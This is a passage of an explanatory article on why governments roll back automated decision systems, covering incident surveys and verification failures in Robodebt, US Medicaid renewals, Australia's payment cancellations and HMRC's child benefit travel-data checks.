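# Rollbacks of automated decision systems and the verification failures behind them

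## Automated decisions, rollbacks and the public record of them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or prepares one that a person only has to confirm. Public bodies use such systems to check benefit claims, sort visa applications and rate the risk that a child will come to harm. Companies use them to price houses and answer customers. Some of these organisations have withdrawn the automation because errors came to light, which is called a *rollback*. Britain had two in August 2020, according to The Next Web's *Will the UK's housebuilding algorithm join the government's growing AI graveyard?* (2020). The government scrapped a visa algorithm after critics alleged that it favoured white applicants. England then followed Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in dropping a model that had calculated school exam results, after evidence emerged that it had penalised poorer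 pupils.

*Verification* means checking that a system's decisions are correct and permitted, before launch and while the system runs. It might have caught such faults sooner.

### The vocabulary in one invented case

Suppose a benefits office pays 10,000 people a month, and anyone who earned more than £1,000 that month is not entitled to the payment. The office writes a software rule that stops the payment if the wage record shows more than £1,000. In the first month, the software cannot match 200 people to a single wage record, for example because two claimants share a name and birth date, and passes their cases to staff. These are *exceptions*, cases that a person must handle because the system cannot or should not settle them alone. The *exception rate* is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The software settles the other 9,800 cases, stopping 400 payments and releasing 9,400.

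Of the 400 people whose payment stopped, 300 had earned too much. The other 100 only appeared to have done so, because their employer paid December's wages late and two months' pay arrived in January. Each of those 100 is a *false positive*, a case that the system flags or penalises although nothing is wrong with it. Suppose too that 50 of the 9,400 released payments went to people whose employer never reported their earnings. The system has then made 150 wrong decisions. Its *error rate*, the share of decisions that are wrong, is 150 in 9,800 (1.5%) across all its decisions and 100 in 400 (25%) across the payments it stopped. Both figures are correct, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows which decisions it covers.

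Under *human review*, a caseworker with the power to change the outcome would examine a flagged case before the payment is stopped. If the caseworker confirms the flag without examining the case, that is not human review, and the software is still an automated decision system.

Without review, the office corrects wrong decisions only when people complain. Suppose 80 of the 400 people appeal and the office overturns 60 of the stops. The *reversal rate*, the share of re-examined decisions that are overturned, is then 75%. That is three times the 25% error rate among all stopped payments, because people who know they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Another 40 people whose payments were also wrongly stopped never appeal, and no statistic includes them. The reversal rate equals the error rate only if the re-examined cases are representative. If the office had re-examined 80 of the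 400 stops at random, it could have expected to overturn about 20, or 25%.

If the first wrong stops happen in January and the office recognises the fault in September, the *detection delay* is eight months. *Redress* means correcting the old decisions and repaying or compensating the people affected.

### Four kinds of rollback

The office now has several options, which help different people. It can withdraw the rule permanently, as England did with the exam model, or it can pause the rule, look for the fault and decide later whether to switch it back on.

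An agency can also keep the software and put a person back into the process. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions did something close to this with universal credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The department had been suspending payments automatically when its fraud detector marked a claim as suspicious. The magazine Big Issue reported that in January 2024 an official told a parliamentary committee the department had dropped the practice after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. A review team may still suspend a payment if the claimant does not supply evidence in time or if the risk of fraud or error is high, according to *Social Security Benefits* (Maynard, 2024), a written answer on the department's behalf. Michigan went further and passed a law in 2017 that required manual fraud detection, after its unemployment agency's software had wrongly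 accused people of fraud, according to *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022).

Withdrawing a system, pausing it or restoring a human step changes only future decisions. The hypothetical office could scrap its rule in September and still owe 100 people money for January. To repay them all, it has to reopen all 400 stops and decide them again, because reviewing only the appeals would miss the 40 people who did not appeal. Only this fourth kind of rollback makes redress possible, and an organisation can carry out any of the others without it.

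### Sixty-one public systems, and two groups of 31

Two surveys have tried to count rollbacks. The Data Justice Lab, a research group, produced one of them, *Automating Public Services*, with support from the foundation Carnegie UK. Between February and September 2020, its researchers asked experts in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States which government systems they knew had been paused or cancelled. The researchers added cases from keyword searches of news reports, government documents and organisations' websites. They found 61 cases, 33 of them in North America, and acknowledge that the list may be incomplete.

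Redden and colleagues count any technical system "designed to help or replace human decision making", so their list includes tools that only inform an official as well as software that makes the decision. Policing and law account for 32 of the 61 systems, the detection of welfare and benefit fraud for 12, child protection for 5 and education for 4.

Not all 61 entries are rollbacks. Eighteen are bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition, that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, though they suspect that some of the police forces concerned had already tried the technology through outside suppliers. Three systems ended during development and nine after a pilot. Agencies stopped the other 31 after putting them to use. Critical or investigative media coverage played a part in 17 of those 31 cancellations, and government review or legal challenge in 18.

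Redden and colleagues also recorded why each system ended. In 31 cases (32 elsewhere in their report), one factor was concern inside government about effectiveness, meaning whether the system did what its designers intended. This count is by reason, whereas the earlier count of 31 is by stage. With 61 systems in all, the two groups must share at least one system and could share all 31, but the published totals don't show how many they share. The totals therefore don't establish that 31 systems went into use and then failed for lack of effectiveness.

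The reasons also overlap. Civil society criticism or protest appears in 26 cases, critical media investigation in 24, legal action in 19, and concern within government about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination in 13. All ten categories together have 147 entries for 61 systems, or about 2.4 reasons per system, so the shares add up to more than 100% and no one reason explains the rollbacks as a whole. Some labels cover more than their wording suggests; for example, nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing.

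Doubts about effectiveness are also very different from a measured error rate, and sometimes they are a sign that verification worked. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive policing system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided against adopting it. In a count of cancelled systems, this case has the same weight as a scheme that sent out thousands of false debt notices.

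### Ninety-one abandonments in an incident database

The newer count comes from *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems. It uses the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. Each entry has a field describing how the responsible organisation responded. The researchers searched this field for 13 words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found 143 matches. They read each one and discarded 52 because no AI system was involved or the system had not been abandoned. The remaining 91 cases run from 2016 to 2025.

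In 77 of the 91 cases (85%), the organisation abandoned the system after deployment. Problems with the system's performance, in a pilot or in regular use, were a reason in 23 cases, about a quarter. Ethical concerns were a reason in 81 cases. As in the older survey, a case can have several reasons.

Chappidi and Singh were looking for abandonment, so they excluded systems that the owner updated or later brought back, which a study of rollbacks would include. This leaves out systems that were paused and restarted, and presumably those that stayed in service with a caseworker added. Such outcomes are common enough that the researchers say abandoned systems are likely to be resurrected. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and went on running them in Pittsburgh.

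What makes the paper especially useful is that its authors also asked practitioners directly. They recruited people who commission, build or monitor AI systems through professional networks and kept 28 responses. These described 12 systems that the organisation had abandoned and five more that, in the respondent's view, it should have abandoned but did not. The reasons look very different from those in the database:

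| Factor in the decision | Database cases (of 91) | Practitioner cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or protest from those affected, experts or the public | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Difficulties in development, including poor performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
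| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The database figures are approximate, since the paper's text and summary table disagree on several of them (26 cases of development difficulties against 23, for instance). The 17 cases from volunteers are few, and neither they nor the 91 are a random sample. Many of the 17 also ended before deployment, so the public had nothing to protest and regulators had nothing to examine. Still, a gap between 89% and 18% is hard to put down to chance. Someone who knew only the database would conclude that organisations give up AI systems mainly over ethics, whereas the practitioners' cases point to bad data and tight budgets.

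### Why no failure rate follows

Neither survey can give a failure rate, because each supplies at best the number of failures, without the total number of systems. The 4.3% obtained by dividing 91 by 2,109 is the share of recorded controversies that ended in a recorded abandonment, and it leaves out systems that work without controversy. Nobody could say how many systems the 61 found by Redden and colleagues came from, because most of the governments they studied published no register of their automated systems. In aviation, by contrast, airlines' passenger miles are known, so the AI Incident Database, another public collection, can report that deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970 relative to distance flown, which a count of crashes alone could not show.

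Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three quantities that a raw count of incidents mixes together. In simplified form:

recorded failures = amount of use × failures per unit of use × share of failures that reach the record

The same number of recorded failures can result from very different failure rates. If one failure in ten is recorded, ten recorded failures could come from 1,000 systems of which 10% fail or from 10,000 systems of which 1% fail. A rising count is also ambiguous, because wider use or more interest from journalists would raise it without any system getting worse.

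The last term in that product is probably small. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a case must pass to enter a public database: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as a failure of AI, a record of it must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through 70% of cases (an invented figure), only 12% would enter the database. Slow and diffuse harm is least likely to get through. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever naming the pattern.

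Some quiet withdrawals are known only because a journalist went looking. *Councils scrapping use of algorithms in benefit and welfare decisions* (Marsh, 2020) found that about 20 British councils had stopped using algorithms in these decisions without drawing attention to it. In January 2025, *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had shelved at least half a dozen AI prototypes. The news came out through freedom of information requests, and the department's annual report had presented two of the projects as successes, according to Tech Monitor.

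Official inventories could in principle supply the missing denominator. The US government's 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses of AI, of which agencies had retired roughly 9%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That is about 320 retired uses in one government, compared with the 91 abandonments that Chappidi and Singh found worldwide over a decade. The difference suggests that the press misses many retirements, but the 9% is not a failure rate either. The inventory mixes plans and pilots with working systems and leaves out the Defense Department, and an agency may retire a tool that made no mistakes. For example, Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports that Britain's technology ministry closed several AI pilots as part of a change of strategy. The totals also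 depend on how agencies report. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425 in a year, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's reporting had changed far more than its use of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies compile the lists themselves and that some entries lack the identifiers needed to track a system from year to year.

The cases that reach the public are those that editors considered newsworthy. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents, that contributors submit only a very small fraction of those to the AI Incident Database, and that almost all the reports are in English. As a result, large, English-speaking companies are over-represented, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also notes. The AIAAIC Repository began in 2019 as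 a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. AIAAIC says in its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that it is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm, or in which secrecy contributed to a backlash. Given that origin and those interests, the collection will naturally contain many ethical concerns. Researchers then narrow the selection further. For *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) chose 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with the algorithm being abandoned, partly by how much public documentation each campaign had left.

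Missing withdrawals make failure look rarer than it is, while a sample made up of scandals makes it look like the usual outcome. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't correct for them or tell from these counts whether most automated systems fail or only a few do. The counts do show that by 2020 governments had stopped at least 31 systems that were already in use. To measure an error rate, someone has to check a random sample of decisions from a single system, using the organisation's own files, which hold every decision, including the correct ones.

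## Checking that the coded rule is correct and lawful

To check a sample of decisions, a reviewer needs to know the correct decision in each case. For a public benefit, the law determines that decision. Verification therefore starts with comparing the rule in the software to the rule in the statute, which an agency can do before the system decides any cases. If the coded rule is wrong, the software repeats the mistake in every case the rule applies to.

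Officials usually translate the statute into *business rules*, which are plain instructions such as "stop the payment if monthly earnings exceed £1,000", and programmers turn those rules into code. Ordinary software testing compares the code with the business rules, so it cannot reveal that the officials misread the law or that Parliament has since changed it.

### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

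Australia pays benefits fortnightly, and under the Social Security Act 1991 the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Someone whose work dries up gets help at that time, whatever they earned earlier in the year. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits, while the Department of Social Services looked after the policy and the law. In 2015 Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from its final report. The calculation went as follows:

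1. The software compared the year's pay that an employer had reported to the tax office with the earnings that the person had declared to Human Services.
2. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
3. If the person did not reply, did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
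4. It then recalculated each fortnight's benefit as if the person had earned the average.
5. If the recalculated benefit was lower than the actual payment, the system recorded the difference as a debt and could add a penalty of 10%. The department took the money out of current benefits or tax refunds, or brought in debt collectors.

Suppose someone is out of work for 13 fortnights, claims benefit and correctly declares no earnings. The same person then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 over the other 13 fortnights of the year. This person owes nothing. Assume, for illustration, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging then gives:

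A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.50 = A$450 "overpaid" per fortnight

A$450 × 13 fortnights on benefit = A$5,850

With the penalty, the demand comes to A$6,435. Suppose a second person earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the same 13 fortnights and declared no earnings. That person does owe A$5,850. Both people have the same annual pay, benefit history and declarations, so no formula that uses only the annual total can be right about both.

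Steady earnings like the second person's were rare. An expert who analysed government data for the royal commission reported in The Conversation that, among recipients with earnings, income was stable over a financial year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of the others had periods when their income differed from their own average by over A$200 a fortnight. The assumption behind the calculation was therefore false for at least nine in ten of the people with earnings. These figures are not an error rate for the debts, because some people with uneven earnings had also under-declared them.

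Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. A mismatch then only prompted a manual review, and staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer looked through the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific pay details. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income. Robodebt dropped the officer's examination and the enquiry to the employer, and the department planned to apply it to 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves, and the pay in question could be five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

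Averaging was meant for people who gave no better information, and they turned out to be the majority. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, yet the department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system, according to the royal commission's overview. Even people who replied truthfully could end up with an incorrect debt, because in the first letter the department asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period, and those who confirmed a correct annual total got no warning that the software would average it.

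Deanna Amato's case closely resembles the invented one. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department calculated a debt of A$2,754 by averaging, sent its letters to her old address and seized her tax refund, although she did not know the debt existed.

### Five years of legal warnings

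The legal objection to averaging is that it does not show that a person owes a debt. As Amato's lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid argued in their court submissions, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" the person was not entitled to it. Entitlement depended on the person's earnings in a particular fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of those earnings.

Lawyers at Social Services saw the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, according to the legal magazine LSJ, the department received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". In February 2015 Human Services told two ministers in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law, based on advice from Social Services. The minister for social services agreed that the departments should work on one. But by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. Its drafters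 had left out any mention of averaging and had written, falsely, that income would be assessed the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior manager at Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing it.

The scheme grew quickly, and by the end of 2016 the press was carrying many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts. In January 2017 Human Services paused the online system to deal with practical faults, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. On 10 January a Human Services lawyer told a colleague that the argument for averaging was "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Social Services obtained a new opinion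 from an in-house lawyer who, without citing any statute or judgment, thought averaging permissible "as a last resort" when someone had had the chance to supply information and had not.

Social Services sent the Ombudsman the new opinion and left out the one from 2014. When he asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data, though that had been part of the plan from the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

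In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the business rules accurately captured the requirements of law and policy. The online system resumed, and for the next two years ministers cited his report as proof that the system was legal. But he had decided not to ask in the report whether legislation authorised averaging. The Act was public, so a reviewer could have asked which section allowed an official to treat an average as a fortnight's earnings, even if the departments withheld documents.

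Meanwhile, some people were winning appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside a number of debts because an average could not by itself prove what someone had earned. Human Services disagreed, and its arrangements with Social Services required it to refer such decisions to that department so the two could consider appealing to the tribunal's higher level. Instead, it obtained other evidence in those cases and kept averaging everyone else's pay. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

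The reversal rate on appeal is a poor guide to the error rate, but the reasons for a reversal can show that the rule itself may be wrong. A tribunal that accepts someone's payslips settles only that case, whereas a finding that averaging cannot prove a debt applies to every averaged debt. A single finding of that kind is reason enough to re-examine the rule.

In mid-2018 one of these decisions finally reached Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. In August the firm sent a draft stating clearly that the law did not permit averaging employer-reported income to determine entitlement. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it, and the head of the department later said she had not known of it until November 2019, as Lawyers Weekly reported.

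Two people then took the government to court. In the first case, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that the debt had no legal basis, and Human Services recalculated it to zero to try to avoid a judgment. The second case was Amato's. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government conceded, and The Canberra Times reported that the judge noted in the orders that there had been "no probative material" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly income. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer base debts solely on averaging. The government later refunded about 381,000 people.

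Robodebt's detection delay was about four years, counted from the first debts in 2015, but government lawyers had identified the fault before the first debt notice went out.

### Medicaid: one decision for a whole household

State systems in the US made a simpler mistake with Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. States run Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) under federal rules. In 2023 they were resuming regular eligibility checks after a pandemic measure had kept people enrolled. At each renewal, a state must first try to confirm a person's eligibility from data it already holds, such as wage records. If the data are sufficient, the state renews the cover automatically. Otherwise it sends a form, and people who do not return it can lose their cover.

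Federal rules require a separate Medicaid renewal decision for each person, but some states' systems made one decision for the whole household. If the data left a question open about one member, the state sent a form covering everyone. If nobody returned it, the whole family lost coverage, including members whom the state could have renewed automatically. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal Medicaid agency, described the fault in a letter to the states on 30 August 2023, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level*.

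Children were especially exposed because their income limits are higher. In most states an adult qualifies for Medicaid with an income of up to 133% of the federal poverty level, whereas the median limit for children is 255%. In one of the letter's examples, Maria, aged 35, lives with her son John, who is 4, and the state's data show a household income of 200% of the poverty level. The state's limit is 133% for adults and 210% for children. John therefore qualifies, and the state must renew his cover at once. Maria is over the limit on the available data, so the state sends her a form. If she never returns it, she should lose her cover and John should keep his, but a system that decides by household would end cover for both.

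CMS told every state to test the renewal logic in its system and report by 13 September. On 21 September, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that 30 states had found the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover. HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries* notes that the 30 were 29 states and Washington, D.C. Once they knew what to look for, they identified the fault in about three weeks. The rule was longstanding, so they could have run the same test before they began the renewals.

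States had removed at least 7.1 million people from Medicaid for all reasons by 20 September, according to Healthcare Finance News. Half a million is about 7% of that total. This share covers only one fault, so it is not the overall error rate of the removals. The half-million may also include people who were no longer eligible, because CMS ordered states to reinstate full households if they could not quickly identify the affected individuals. CMS also required states to submit evidence by 31 December 2024 that they complied with the renewal rules, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unwinding Watch*.

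### The Targeted Compliance Framework: from "must" to "may"

A correct rule can also become unlawful while the software stays the same. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system of penalties for unemployed people on benefits. They must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments, and they collect demerits if they fail without a valid reason. After five demerits and an assessment of whether they can meet the requirements, they may enter a "penalty zone". The first failure in this zone costs them one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation, after which they must wait four weeks and reapply.

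Until April 2022, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse before a payment was cancelled. If the person had none, the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled under the law. The officer recorded the failure and the software cancelled the payment automatically, which was consistent with the law.

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may", so an officer who found no reasonable excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day. Neither the software nor the procedure changed. When an officer recorded a failure, the system still cancelled the payment immediately, and nobody decided whether cancellation was appropriate.

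The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) puts the number of people affected at 964. Some copies of the text appear to give 9,642 because the marker for footnote 2 runs into the figure, but the report's timeline clearly prints 964. All of these cancellations were unlawful, including any that a careful officer would have chosen to make. It is unknown how many of the 964 would have kept their payment under a proper decision, because nobody considered at the time whether they should. Verification of a discretionary decision therefore has to establish that someone actually made it, as well as whether the result was reasonable.

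The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the policy, meant the amendment to support existing practice. Its policy team assumed the department's lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied. The lawyers told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia came close to catching the error in April 2021, a month before the bill went to Parliament, when its staff asked for more detail on the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". After the meeting, an official at the department wrote that the bill was not expected to change any process and that Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not show the Ombudsman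 any record of how it had reached that view.

Later testing also missed the error. The department's tests found some ordinary programming faults, including two that had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. The repair created another fault, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The designers had not intended any of these results, but they had intended the automatic cancellations. The department tested its software against the business rules, and the Ombudsman found no assurance that anyone had tested it against the legislation. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in law, but its staff believed the automation was lawful and so had no reason to flag it.

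External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. By then the unlawful cancellations had continued for 17 months. The department took nearly six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the lawyers' discovery. The Ombudsman considered the draft reason enough to stop without further delay. The royal commission had published its findings on Robodebt, including an account of neglected draft advice, two months before the lawyers raised the problem.

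The fault also affected more than one provision. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reported that the software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation. The 2022 Act had required the head of the department to issue protections for people using digital services, but these still did not exist more than three years later.

In August 2025 the head of the department promised not to resume cancellations until the process demonstrably complied with the law (DEWR, *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). On 19 October 2026 the department announced that some of the powers would return a week later. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, objected that the department had not adequately shown how its processes now dealt with unlawful decisions (*Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, 2026). The group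 also said that more than 80,000 cancellations took place in a single year before the pause. That figure covers a broader set of cancellations than the 964. By late October a local union branch was joining protests against the returning penalties (Wardley, *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed*, 2026).

### Legal sign-off on the actual rule

A lawyer who approves an automated decision system needs to see the rule as the software will apply it, including what happens when a person does not reply. Lawyers drafted and approved the wording of the 2022 amendment without comparing it with the cancellation process, and no one asked them to approve the software meant to carry it out.

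Lawyers reviewed Robodebt's use of averaging and objected, but officials could advance the proposal without passing on the objection. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the point go to ministers with it. Under that rule, the Cabinet committee would have received the 2014 advice in March 2015. The commission also recommended that the departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not. Officials would then have had to finalise the Clayton Utz draft, or record why they had not, by November 2018, a year before the scheme ended. The department's draft advice on the cancellations took about six months to finalise.

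The government accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations in full or in principle (*Government Response*). In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that these reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures. The Robodebt record gives this view some support, since officials willing to omit averaging from a Cabinet proposal could also have omitted it from a request for legal advice. The commission also recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. This recommendation is harder to evade, because anyone with the Act and the averaging formula could have worked out that they did not match.

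### Test cases worked out by hand

To test a rule this way, someone who knows the law writes down the facts of a case and works out the correct result on paper. A tester then enters the same facts into the system and compares the two. The paper answer must come from the statute, because a tester who starts from the business rules will reproduce any mistake in them. One short case for each of the three systems would have revealed the fault:

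| Facts | Result under the law | Result from the system |
|---|---|---|
| No earnings in 13 fortnights on benefit, A$26,000 in the other 13, no reply to the letter | No debt | Debt of A$5,850 plus penalty (with the illustrative taper) |
| Maria and John, income at 200% of the poverty level, form not returned | John keeps his cover | Both lose their cover |
| Third failure in the penalty zone: a missed morning appointment without a reasonable excuse, attended that afternoon | An officer decides whether to cancel | Automatic cancellation once the officer records the failure |

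Testers need cases in which the simplification changes the result, such as earnings that vary within the year or relatives whose eligibility differs. Robodebt's calculation would have been correct for a person who earned the same amount every fortnight, and testing a Medicaid household in which everyone qualifies on the available data would have revealed no error either.

One such case may not be enough. CMS also describes a family of three, Martin, Tina and their daughter Susie, whose income is 90% of the poverty level. All three are under the income limit, but the state needs more information about Martin on another eligibility condition. Tina and Susie must keep their coverage even if Martin never returns his form. If a state had read about Maria and John and repaired its system by giving children a separate check, the system would protect Susie but still wrongly remove Tina, because the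 separate check applies only to children.

Hand-worked cases will also have the wrong expected result if the person who writes them shares the designers' misreading of the law. Officials at both Australian agencies believed that the 2022 amendment changed nothing, and any of them might have written "payment cancelled" in the middle column of the table. It is therefore safer to give the task to someone who did not help design the rule and who works only from the text of the law.

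### Linking each change in the law to the code

Software does not update itself when Parliament amends the law. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission called Robodebt "extremely rigid" because its rules, once programmed, stayed in place until a person changed them. An agency can guard against outdated rules with a register that links every provision of the law to the business rule and code that apply it. When Parliament amends a provision, the register shows which parts of the system need review. Someone then has to change those parts or record why they can stay as they are.

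For the Australian cancellations, the entry would have linked the section containing "must" to the step at which the software stopped the payment. In April 2021 the two agencies discussed whether the bill would affect processes in general and agreed that it would not. Using the register, they would have had to identify the point at which an officer decides whether to cancel. The process had no such point, and the amendment would not take effect for another year.

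Agencies also need to retest a system when the law changes, even if the officials who drafted the amendment expect it to change nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance on automated decisions, quoted in the office's 2025 report, tells agencies to base their tests on the legislation, repeat them whenever they modify the system, and keep monitoring its decisions. The department ran its functional tests before software releases. In 2022 the law changed but the software did not, so this schedule gave the department no reason to test cancellations.

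## Checking the data, and checking again when a pilot is scaled up

A lawful rule that is coded correctly still produces wrong decisions if the data is wrong. In Britain, people can generally claim child benefit only while living in the UK, and nobody disputed that rule in 2025. That year, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that also pays the benefit, suspended payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had emigrated. By late July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of them were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive (Marks, 2026).

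HMRC had good reason to look for child benefit claimants who had emigrated. In 2024-25 it paid £13.3 billion in child benefit, including an estimated £270 million (2%) overpaid through fraud and error. Parents who claim for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without reporting it can keep receiving the money for years. These figures, and the fullest account of what went wrong, are in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

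### What a missing return journey shows

Airlines must send passengers' details to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before each international flight. HMRC used these records as follows:

1. It sent the Home Office the names, birth dates, National Insurance numbers and addresses of a batch of claimants.
2. The Home Office looked for them in the flight records and returned everyone who appeared to have been out of the UK for 12 weeks or more.
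3. HMRC removed some of these matches through checks of its own, for example if the claimant had died or no longer received the benefit.
4. For the rest, staff opened an enquiry, suspended the payments at once and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of residence.
5. Staff decided each case on the evidence the claimant sent. If the claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

In such data, an absence is a departure with no recorded return, and either the departure or the missing return can be wrong. Airlines send the details before the journey, so the records include people who never travelled. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a mother who lost her payments over a flight she did not board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out and came home by ferry or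 train had no return record, because HMRC and the Home Office at first compared claims with flights only. Border-control data could not fill the gaps, because Britain does not collect them for people leaving, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing.

Someone who flies to France for a week and returns by ferry therefore leaves the same flight record as someone who emigrates. No rule that uses only flights can classify both correctly, just as no formula that used only annual pay could give the correct result for both workers in the Robodebt example. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish residence on their own and were only a starting point for enquiries.

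### The pilot and its employment check

The Digital Economy Act allowed HMRC and the Home Office to share the data but required them to run a pilot first. Between March and December 2024, HMRC tested a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC removed 79 of them through its minor checks.

Experienced compliance officers then looked up the remaining 4,183 people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct income tax. If a claimant had kept working in the UK during or after the supposed absence, the officer dropped the case and the payments continued. This removed 527 people, about 12% of the original matches. Officers had to use some judgement, because a company director or an employee of an international firm can be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The check could not help self-employed people,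 who are outside PAYE.

HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and found that 2,245 of them (61%) were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It judged the pilot a success. The other 1,411 people were eligible, but HMRC stopped their money until they could prove where they lived. The employment check had missed these people, who made up 73% of the 1,938 eligible people in the matches.

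### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC had planned to staff the full scheme with officers who had done similar work on tax credits, an older benefit. Those officers were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff, for whom it considered the PAYE check too complicated. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check to the end of the process, after the suspension.

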